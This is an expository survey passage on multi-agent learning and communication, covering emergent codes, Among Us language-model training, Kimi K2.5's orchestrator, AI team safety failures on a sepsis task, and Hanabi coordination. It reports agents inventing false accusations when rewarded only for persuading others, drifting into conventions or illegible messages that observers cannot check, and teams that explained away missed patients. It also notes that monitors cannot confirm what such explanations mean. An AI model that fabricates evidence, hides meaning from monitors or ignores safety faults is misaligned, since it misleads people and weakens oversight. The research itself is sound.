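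Agents can communicate successfully without sharing a code. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) puts a sender and a receiver in separate rooms. The sender sees which of several states holds and sends a signal, and the receiver acts on it. Both get the same reward, but the sender never sees the action. All the groups learned to coordinate perfectly, but in some pairs an agent used a signal for one state when sending and would have taken it to mean another when receiving. Nothing exposed the mismatch, because each agent only had to understand the other.

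When a newcomer joined such a pair, the group failed to coordinate successfully again. Groups of at least three agents that all interacted with each other avoided the problem. The same weakness could affect a person and a machine that have only practised with each other, although Kondylidis and colleagues used only artificial agents.

### Teaching agents a language people know

An outsider could learn the three prisoners' code in a minute, but codes for larger problems can be harder to read. In another riddle from the team's earlier paper, prisoners stand in a line, each sees only the hats in front, and each in turn must name the colour of their own. In the best plan, the first speaker uses their answer to tell the others whether the number of blue hats is even. Teams of three and five agents learned exactly this code. In teams of 12 or more, the first answer matched this code only about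 half the time, as it would by chance, yet the teams scored close to the optimum. The researchers believed several agents' answers carried the information, but did not decode it.

One alternative is to teach agents a human-designed language from the start. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with a few words such as "prey" and "north". A hand-written program supplied the correct description of what each agent saw. While multi-agent PPO trained the agents to act, supervised learning trained them to produce these descriptions and match them to observations.

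On five tasks, including hunting and foraging, these agents used messages averaging only 1.19 words and outperformed three kinds of agent that invented their own codes. Learning the language helped even agents that never sent a message, which suggests that they also learned from it what to notice. When agents were teamed with partners from other training runs instead of their original teammates, performance dropped clearly for those with invented codes but only moderately for those taught the language.

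To test whether people could direct the agents, the researchers typed messages giving the direction of an imaginary prey. The agents generally became more likely to move that way, though the effect of "west" was less clear. This is evidence that the agents respond to the words, but no outside participants tried to work with them. The language also covers only what its designers judged relevant to each task.

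### Training language models to talk

Language models already know English, so training can focus on what to say. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a version of the game Among Us in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Four crewmates complete tasks in a grid of rooms while one impostor tries to kill them. When a player finds a body, everyone talks and then votes on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting the impostor.

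Winning is a poor guide to which remarks helped, so Sarkar and colleagues added two training signals. For listening, each crewmate must predict the impostor after every message, and training raises the probability it gives to the right player. For speaking, a crewmate's reward is the change in the other players' beliefs:

reward for a message = B(after) − B(before)

Here B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true impostor. If a message raises three crewmates' probabilities from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the speaker receives a reward of 0.8. This rewards the speaker directly for influencing listeners, and it requires a training program that has access to the impostor's identity.

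The 1.5-billion-parameter base model won less than 20% of games. The full method won about twice as often as reinforcement learning on game rewards alone. Most of the improvement came from the listening signal, and the speaking reward added relatively little. The crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games against impostors trained to mislead them.

The crewmates learned to accuse suspects and cite evidence, such as a player leaving the room where the body was, but they invented some of it. This is unsurprising, because the speaking reward is the same for a false statement as for a true one if it turns the others against the real impostor.

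The training also produced conventions that outsiders could not have followed. When all the crewmates learned at once, some teams stopped talking and voted out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail if the impostor knew about the convention or if a crewmate had not learned it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed. They also penalised the models for moving too far from the original model's language. When that penalty was too weak, the discussions turned into random fragments of text.

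### Keeping the words and their meanings

Such drift is an old problem. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents that had first learned to communicate in human language moved away from it once training rewarded only success at the task, though their messages remained useful to each other. A single model can drift too. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) explains that when the reward covers only the final answer, nothing keeps the written reasoning in ordinary language, and readers sometimes find it illegible.

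Some systems exchange internal network states instead of text. These states can carry more information, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that observers cannot read them.

Readable English may not be enough either. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) studied two models trained together much like a sender and receiver. One writes an English explanation of a language model's internal activity, and the other reconstructs that activity from the text. Denamganaï proved that the reconstruction score cannot show whether the words mean what an outside reader takes them to mean. If the writer swapped words consistently and its partner swapped them back, the score would stay the same, just as the prisoners' score would if they all swapped the meanings of "on" and "off".

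In his tests, other models read the explanations and tried to pick out a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled evidence and 100 is perfect, a language model acting as judge scored 12 with one monitored model's explanations and about 25 with another's. It scored 92 to 100 when it could read the conversation itself. The explanations usually identified the right conversation but left out or got wrong the details that separated true accounts from false ones. The training had never required those details, and a private code did not explain the failure.

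A more direct check is whether two agents apply a term to the same cases. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests agents on shared events, then restricts them to terms on which they rarely disagree. This reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. Two agents can pass the test and still use a word differently from people, so a version for human readers would also need people to judge the events.

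Work on reference games, where a speaker describes one of several items and a listener must identify it, has involved people more. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains a vision-language model as the speaker, with rewards from a second model that estimates where a human listener would look while taking in the description. This produced better descriptions than rewarding the final choice alone, although a model still stood in for the human listener during training.

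*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trains language models to develop short references over repeated rounds. Its automated tests use GPT-4o-mini as the listener, after a small pilot in which the model performed similarly to human listeners. The researchers also collected 200 games in which paid participants described items to GPT-4o without knowing that their partner was a model. These games are evidence of how people form conventions with a machine listener, while the pilot is better evidence of how well people can follow a speaker.

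## Kimi K2.5: an orchestrator that learns to split up work

Many tasks require deciding first whether to use a team at all, then how many parts to split the work into and who should do each. The StarCraft units and the prisoners did not face the first decision, because they belonged to teams of a fixed size. In early 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a language model that it had trained to make all three decisions and hand the parts to other language-model agents.

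### When dividing work pays

A second worker can do the whole job alongside the first, or take over part of it. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, call workers of the first kind generalists and workers of the second kind specialists. They predict which will emerge from how much of the task two agents can do at the same time. The prediction adapts Amdahl's law, a rule from 1967 for how much faster a program runs when several processors share it. For two agents, the speed-up from working as generalists is

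S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₘ/sₘ)

where fᵢ is the share of the total time that subtask i takes. The factor sᵢ is 2 if both agents can do that subtask at once and 1 if they must take turns.

Suppose a cook working alone needs 20 steps to make onion soup: 4 to carry the onion to the pot, 10 for cooking, 3 to fetch a bowl and 3 to serve. With two of everything and plenty of room, two cooks work twice as fast, so the speedup S is 2. With only one pot, the 10 cooking steps cannot be done in parallel, so S = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33. If the cooks must also take turns at the bowls and the serving counter, only the 4 carrying steps can be done in parallel, so S = 1/(0.8/1 + 0.2/2) = 1.11. A second cook who copies the first then adds little speed, and would do better to fetch the bowl while the soup cooks.

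Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the prediction in simulated kitchens based on the video game Overcooked. They trained pairs of cooks with PPO and scored how much the two specialised, from 0 if both did the same mix of jobs to 1 if they had no job in common. In small kitchens of equal size, the average score was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. The formula predicted with 91% accuracy whether a pair would specialise, but its accuracy fell to 74% across a more varied set of 3,200 kitchens.

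One reason is that agents also specialise when the task is merely hard to learn. In a further experiment, the researchers enlarged the kitchen without changing the best way to cook. For three-onion soup, the average specialisation score rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while the reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. The agents had apparently settled for narrow jobs because those were easier to learn. So when trained agents divide their work in some way, that is weak evidence that the division is good.

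The formula also ignores coordination overhead and assumes that all agents are equally skilled. Even so, the original law gives a useful upper limit on how much a large team can speed up a job. If 100 agents can share 90% of a job and one agent must do the rest, the team can finish at most 1/(0.1 + 0.9/100) = 9.2 times faster than a single agent.

### Roles for a fixed team

Earlier work taught agents to divide labour by giving them roles. In ROMA (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), each StarCraft unit repeatedly samples a role, a short list of numbers, from a distribution that depends on what the unit observes. A separate network turns the role into the weights of the unit's own action-value network, so units with similar roles act alike. One extra training term makes a unit's role recognisable from its behaviour over time, which keeps the role from changing at every step. Another pushes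 any two units towards either similar roles or clearly different behaviour.

RODE, by Wang, Gupta and colleagues in the same year, instead trains a model to predict each action's effects, then groups actions with similar effects into roles. A role selector assigns each unit a role for several steps at a time, and the unit chooses only among that role's actions, so it has far fewer options to explore. Mieczkowski and colleagues count both methods among the work that treats specialisation as desirable without examining when it is. Both methods also divide work among units the game already supplies, whereas Kimi K2.5 decides how many workers to use.

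### Only the orchestrator learns

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), from Moonshot, calls the model that decides how to split up the work the orchestrator. Besides search, browsing and programming tools, the orchestrator has one tool for creating a sub-agent and another for assigning it a task. To create a sub-agent, it writes a name and a description of the role, including the role's boundaries. The sub-agent, also a language model, does its task with its own tools and memory, then returns a single message.

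In one demonstration, a user supplied 32 videos of a computer game, 24 hours in all, and asked for a web page with a timeline. K2.5 created one sub-agent for each video and later nine more to cut clips. Its reasoning refers to an instruction file that recommended parallel sub-agents for large videos, so it did not come up with this approach entirely on its own.

This stage of training changes only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen, meaning they run on saved versions of the model whose weights stay the same. The orchestrator attempts each task several times. The algorithm then adjusts the orchestrator's policy much as PPO does, except that it compares each attempt's reward with the average across attempts instead of a critic's prediction. The orchestrator receives the sub-agents' work only as information, much like the results of a web search.

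The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. First, credit is hard to assign, because the final answer can be right even when a sub-agent made a mistake, or wrong because of one bad search among a hundred good ones. Second, training the orchestrator and sub-agents together is unstable. Freezing the sub-agents gives the orchestrator something close to an ordinary single-agent problem, as Garrido-Merchán's account of fixed partners implies. Kimi's user guide, *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, compares the system to a football team in which only the coach is trained. Moonshot calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, but it is a borderline case of multi-agent reinforcement learning because only one agent learns.

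Frozen sub-agents can't get better at working with this orchestrator, but freezing them probably makes the messages easier for people to read. The crewmates in Among Us developed private conventions when they all learned at once. A frozen sub-agent can't learn a new convention, so the orchestrator has to write instructions that the sub-agent already understands.

### Paying for delegation, then stopping

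Left to the reward for good answers, the orchestrator tends to do everything itself, one step after another. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse. It resembles the small payoff game in which both agents settled for 4 points when 10 were available: an orchestrator that delegates badly at first may learn that delegation doesn't pay before it has learned to do it well. The training reward therefore has three terms:

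r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. With this term alone, the orchestrator could earn reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second term, r_finish, rewards the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The third, r_perf, scores the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

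Time enters through a limit on what the Kimi Team calls critical steps. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator acts and may set a group of sub-agents to work. Only the slowest of them counts:

critical steps = Σ over stages (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

If the orchestrator spends one step assigning work to three sub-agents that need 30, 20 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps (1 + 30), although the four agents took 61 in total. An even split of 20 steps each would count as 21. Adding a fourth sub-agent lowers the count only if it shortens the longest job. The measure approximates waiting time, not total computation, so a hundred sub-agents that take 30 steps each count the same as one that takes 30.

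Moonshot also chose training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searches across many sources, work on very long documents and bulk downloads. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. Because the tasks were chosen to be hard for a single agent, this is better evidence that the orchestrator learned to delegate than that it learned when delegation is unnecessary.

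### How much the sub-agents add

The Kimi Team compared K2.5 working alone with K2.5 as an orchestrator on three tests. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, the score rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, which asks for many items of information, it rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. On a test Moonshot designed to reward splitting up work, it rose from 41.6% to 58.3%.

On WideSearch, the orchestrator also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times sooner than a single agent, and it saved more time at higher targets. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew about fourfold. The orchestrator's time more than doubled, from 0.6 to 1.6 times the reference time, according to the Kimi Team's own figures, though the team describes it as nearly constant.

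A single agent could get about four fifths of the improvement on BrowseComp by clearing its memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, and in the basic test a lone agent that ran out of room failed the question. When the Kimi Team let it discard its history and carry on, it scored 74.9%. Sub-agents also help with this limit, because each has its own memory and passes back only what it found.

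The orchestrator also had more work to draw on, because each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps on BrowseComp, though the orchestrator itself was limited to 15. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of training from the effect of having sub-agents. The natural baseline for that would be an untrained orchestrator with the same tools. The speed-up is the better supported of the two results.

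### Later models and other laboratories

K2.5 could run up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, according to Kimi's launch page. Its successor, K2.6, raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, and its coordinator can reassign work when a sub-agent fails or stalls. Moonshot has not disclosed how K2.6's training differed from K2.5's.

Kimi (2026) introduced the larger K3 in July with examples that included more than 20 sub-agents working at once to analyze 391 gravitational-wave events. K3 also scored 90.4% on BrowseComp with room for a million tokens (word fragments) of text and no special handling of its memory. K3 is stronger than K2.5 in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that room, but the score is consistent with the suspicion that much of K2.5's earlier gain came from having more room for text.

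Prompting an orchestrator, instead of training it, can also produce this kind of division. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a research assistant in which a lead agent plans the search and starts sub-agents that work in parallel. The engineers improved the delegation mainly by rewriting the prompts, for instance to tell the lead agent how to describe a subtask and how many sub-agents to use for a question.

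### Problems outside everyone's subtask

A team can assign every module of a program and still leave nobody responsible for whether the whole program is safe. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of Claude models. They built the teams from finished models, using prompts, tools and rules about who could contact whom, and did not train the models together.

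In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager split it into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message each other. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between these goals, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, which already comes to $1,080 per patient.

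The teams prioritized savings more than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models. But capability does not predict the gap in general. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

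Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group often fail to help. Teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data and less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference was only 4 points among runs that were alike in whether agents tested the program, noticed the problem and tried to fix it.

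This is a statistical association, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. For the news recommender, the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The explanation also reflects less badly on the agents than it seems to, because a coder that keeps to its own module is following instructions, and one that freely rewrites files assigned to others can also do harm.

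Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including having agents review each other's work, even with safety in mind. A group chat helped in some cases. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average, though the gain varied across models. This worked most reliably when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, and the two together added 32 points. The specification alone added 15 points but hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders' individual decisions more cautious.

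It is unclear whether joint training would close the gap. It could teach agents to look beyond their own subtasks, but only if the team's reward falls when they don't. In Moonshot's scheme, r_finish counts completed subtasks, so a fault between two subtasks lowers the reward only if the scoring of the final result detects it.

### The person at either end

K2.5 learned to divide work only among machines. In Kimi's example, a user wants the top three creators in each of 100 niche fields on YouTube. K2.5 first identifies the fields, then creates 100 sub-agents to search them. The user writes the request and receives the list. That user may care more about which fields count as niche and what makes a creator "top" than about anything the sub-agents do. But K2.5's tool for assigning tasks can assign them only to sub-agents, and none of the three reward terms depends on consulting the user.

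K2.6 has a preview feature that lets people, and agents from other developers, join a group as collaborators. The feature is not evidence that the coordinator has learned which parts of a job to leave to people. Kimi warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, and attributes this to training on long, difficult tasks. It advises users who need firm boundaries to write them into the instructions.

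## Hanabi: conventions that strangers and people do not share

K2.5 never has to work with a stranger because its sub-agents are saved versions of itself. Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, has become a common test of whether agents can work with strangers. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on each other for hints. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a benchmark because good players must work out why a partner made a move.

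### What a hint can mean

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on a stack, so the top score is 25. With two players, each holds five cards. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a number and points out every card in a partner's hand that matches. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
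- **Discard a card.** The player draws a replacement, and the team gets a token back.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next card for its stack, it stays there. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

Completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the deck has run out and everyone has had a last turn, or when the team loses its third life. A team that loses its third life officially scores 0, though some researchers count the cards already on the stacks.

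Bard and colleagues calculate that a two-player team can give at most 29 hints: 8 from the starting tokens, 4 from completed stacks and 17 from discards. This is too few to tell players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need to play, so a hint has to convey more than its literal content. If two players have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, the hint "green" also means "play this now". That second meaning depends on their convention, but the card is green whatever the partner intended, so *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls the literal part grounded information.

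Experienced players build further conventions on such inferences, including the finesse. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara play in that order, the red stack is empty, and white is the only colour ready for a 2. Ann tells Cara that one of her cards is a 2. Cara will assume it is the white 2 and play it, but Ben can see that it is the red 2, which would fail. Ann's hint makes sense only if Ben holds the red 1. He therefore plays his newest card, where players using this convention expect the red 1 to be, and Cara's red 2 then succeeds. Ann gets two cards played with one token. If Ben doesn't know the convention, the team loses a life.

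The prisoners in the switch riddle had a channel just for messages. In Hanabi, every hint, play and discard affects the game and may also give the partner information.

### 24 points with a copy, 2.5 with a stranger

Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then a leading self-play method. The agents had different random starting points, and some also had different network designs. They averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but 2.52 when playing with each other.

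The agents had learned incompatible codes. One hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a simpler code, in which an agent hints "blue" to make its partner play the leftmost card.

### Other-Play: shuffling the colours

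Other-Play prevents agents from relying on labels that a stranger might use differently. In Hanabi, it works as follows:

1. The designers list the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. The five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 possible orderings. The numbers are not, since stacks start at 1 and there are more 1s than 5s.
2. At the start of each training game, each agent gets its own random relabelling, so one agent's blue may be the other's red.
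3. The agents play the same game through their different labels and learn from the shared score as usual.

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest return J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average return over all relabellings φ of the partner's policy:

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Hinting "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card" no longer works, because the agent's partner may see a hint about red. Conventions based on numbers still work, and Other-Play agents generally use number hints to tell a partner to play a card.

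Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with and without an extra task, in which the agent predicted whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard, or not known to be either.

| Training method | Average with a copy | Average with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
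| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues think predicting encourages agents to act on grounded information. Neither change lowered the agents' self-play scores much.

Other-Play shuffles the colours, so it still allows any convention that treats them all alike. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The designers must also supply the list of relabellings, and Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that finding one is computationally hard in general. Their alternative, which needs no list, starts from a random player and trains a series of policies, each to play well with the one below it. Hu and colleagues had scored less than 3 points in cross-play with an earlier version, but Cui and colleagues got competitive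 results by training all the levels at the same time.

### Off-Belief Learning: reading the past as if it were random

An agent trained with Off-Belief Learning interprets past actions as if a fixed reference policy, π₀, had chosen them, but plans ahead as if everyone will follow π₁, the new policy it is learning. If π₀ is random, the agent infers nothing about its partner's intentions from past actions, but it can still expect sensible behaviour in the future.

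A small game shows why both assumptions matter. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb at no penalty, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or quit and earn the team 1 point. Bob can also quit, which earns 0.5 points.

Self-play agents signal with the bulb, as the prisoners did with their switch. They score 10 with their training partner, but with partners from other runs they score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. An agent trained to respond to a random Bob quits, because he would guess at random whatever Alice showed him. An Off-Belief Bob ignores the bulb because he treats it as switched by a random player, but he still uses what he sees, so an Off-Belief Alice removes the barrier. This scores 10 − 5 = 5 points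 with any partner trained the same way.

Formally, the value of an action a for a player who has seen the history h is

Q(a | h) = Σ over states s of B₀(s | h) × [R(s, a) + V₁(next state)]

Here B₀(s | h) is the probability of state s if π₀ chose all the past actions. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and V₁ is the expected return if everyone follows π₁ from then on. In Hanabi, training takes four steps:

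1. Run many games with π₀, and use supervised learning to train a belief model that predicts a player's hidden cards from what the player has seen.
2. Let agents play with the current version of π₁. At each turn, draw a plausible hand from the belief model and put it into an imagined copy of the game.
3. Try the chosen action in that copy, let the partner respond using π₁, and add the rewards to the estimated value at the player's next turn.
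4. Move the action's Q-value towards this total.

The finished policy is level 1. The researchers then repeat the process with level 1 as the reference policy to get level 2, and so on. Suppose that, based on the visible cards alone, a green card has a 30% chance of being playable. A level-1 agent keeps that estimate after a hint of "green", because a random partner would have been equally likely to give the hint whether or not the card was playable. A level-2 agent assumes that a level-1 player gave the hint. If a level-1 player is three times as likely to give it when the card is playable as when it is not, the chance rises to (0.3 × 3)/(0.3 × 3 + 0.7), or about 56%.

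Hu and colleagues prove that Off-Belief Learning produces only one new policy from each reference policy, provided that the agent chooses actions with a small, fixed amount of randomness. In principle, separate training runs therefore reach the same policy instead of adopting different arbitrary conventions. The proof covers only games in which players take turns. In a game with one simultaneous move, such as the lever game, Off-Belief Learning is identical to self-play.

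The researchers tested each level with copies of itself, separately trained agents and Clone Bot, a model they trained by behaviour cloning on human games.

| Agent | With a copy | With separately trained agents | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
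| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows how well a team can play without conventions. More than 60% of the cards played at that level had a known colour and number. Most of the improvement after that came at level 2, when agents began to act as if their partner's hints were useful.

Agents that use the same method can thus coordinate almost perfectly, but they can still score poorly with a stranger who has other habits. The level 4 agent averaged 21.78 points with a bot that favoured colour hints and only 14.46 with one that favoured number hints. People often learn a partner's habits during a game, but the agent does not, a limitation that Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

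### First games with people

In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. These averages count cards played before the third life was lost, so both would be lower under official scoring. In 20 comparisons on the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15, worse in three and equally well in two.

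The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 with partners whose training differed only in the random starting point, but it scored only 9.15 with people. This supports Chirra and colleagues' view that a high cross-play score is necessary but not sufficient.

Human partners also vary. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 points for pairs of people on the website Hanab.live. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents trained with human data outscored experts, who had played for more than 500 hours, when each played with a range of strangers. The experts did better than the agents with other experts, although there were too few games in each group for precise estimates. Expertise in Hanabi partly means knowing what a certain kind of partner will do, so it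 helps less with someone who plays differently.

### A good score from a partner nobody wants

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) follows up a 2021 experiment by Siu's group. In that experiment, 29 people played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. Scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it played better.

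Three participants scored 24 in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice, but all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One had totalled 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One likely reason is that experienced players rely on familiar patterns, which an unpredictable partner disrupts. Some participants gave up trying to cooperate after the agent threw away cards they had given it hints about.

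The 2025 experiment had 241 participants and eight bots, including three Off-Belief agents and one that moved at random. Each person played four games with each of two bots, and the researchers discarded the first game with each. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score. They rated both bots' teamwork on a scale up to 35, based on questions about trust, predictability and mutual understanding.

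The Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people can like a learned partner. Other-Play and a related agent, Any-Play, received low ratings even though they had the highest average scores when paired with bots built by other methods. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings this time. A less experienced group of participants could explain the change from the 2021 experiment, in which novices rated the two bots alike.

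Siu and colleagues then checked which measurements predicted the ratings. When they excluded the random bot, the score a person achieved with a bot had a correlation of only 0.20 with the rating, accounting for about 4% of the variation. Including the random bot raised the correlation to 0.35, mainly because people scored poorly with it and disliked it. A bot's average score with bots built by other methods had no significant correlation with its rating.

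The variety of a bot's actions predicted its popularity somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.30. This is a weak reason to train agents to vary their actions, because the three Off-Belief agents had the most varied actions of the seven remaining bots and may have been popular for other reasons. Siu and colleagues also note that people may prefer a partner that does the same thing every time, for instance on a production line.

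### Visible mistakes

Some moves in Hanabi, such as discarding a card that the player knows is playable, are bad whatever the partner does, and people can recognise them at once. In Siu and colleagues' statistical model, each additional such discard per hundred turns was associated with a rating 9 points lower, about a quarter of the scale. Each additional play of a known playable card per hundred turns was associated with a rating about 0.6 points higher.

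The 9-point figure is an extrapolation. Apart from the random bot, none of the bots threw away known playable cards on more than about 0.5% of turns when playing with other bots. Over the range that the researchers observed, the fitted difference is about 4.5 points. Both figures come from a correlation across a few bots that differed in many other ways.

Participants could also press a button when they found a move questionable, which gives more direct evidence. The researchers gave them no examples of such moves beforehand. Of the presses that came after the bot played a card, 43% followed a play that the information available to the bot showed would fail. Of the presses that came after a discard, 13% followed the discard of a card that this information showed was playable. However, playing known unplayable cards did not predict a bot's overall rating, so an irritating move does not necessarily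 decide how people judge the partner.

### Rating cooperation itself

A person's view of a partner can depend on more than the score or a few bad moves. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires to measure that view. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers, for example, whether the partner made its goals clear, and the Teaming Perception Scale covers whether the two partners supported each other and felt like a team.

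In a Hanabi study, 94 students played two games each with a person, a rule-based bot called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. On the first scale, from 1 to 6, the person averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. The sense of being a team followed the same order. Participants learned whether their partner was human after playing but before filling in the questionnaire. This may have affected the small gap between the person and Piers, but it can't explain the much larger gap between Piers and Rainbow.

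Rainbow had learned Hanabi only by playing with Piers, so its low rating is evidence against training an agent with a single partner. The rating is weak evidence about agents such as the Off-Belief ones that Siu and colleagues tested.

### A stand-in for human players

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers human proxies as test partners. These are models that stand in for people, and they were trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab.live. All the games follow the H-Group conventions, a large collection of techniques that players on the site learn and combine.

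Behaviour cloning came first, and it produced fragile players. When the three-player clones played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives in about 71% of games, since one unusual move could lead to situations missing from the recordings. Dizdarević and colleagues then trained the clones further in self-play with independent PPO, while penalising them for moving away from human habits:

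loss = (1 − λ) × PPO loss + λ × D(clone, proxy)

D measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from the original clone's, and λ, between 0.1 and 0.3, sets the weight of that penalty. The two-player proxies scored 22.6 and 23.0 when paired with copies of themselves, 3 to 4 points more than the clones, and almost never lost all their lives. Agents trained without the penalty drifted from the human conventions and coordinated much less well with the proxies.

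The proxies resemble the recorded players in several ways. The two-player versions predicted the exact human move 63% of the time in games not used to train them, slightly less often than the clones did. They also gave hints about as often as people did, and had roughly as much information about the cards they played. But all these checks compare the proxies with the same body of games, or with clones trained on it. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check is to have people play with the proxies, which the team had not yet done.

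To keep developers from tailoring agents to the proxies, the researchers run them on their own server and allow each registered entry 1,000 games. They released only 3,079 human games for training. These were the first two-player results:

| Agent | Human games used | Average with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Agent trained with a cloned human partner | Released games | 19.41 |
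| Agent trained with a varied set of self-play agents | None | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Behaviour cloning | Released games | 2.12 |
| The proxies with each other | Full collection | 22.76 |

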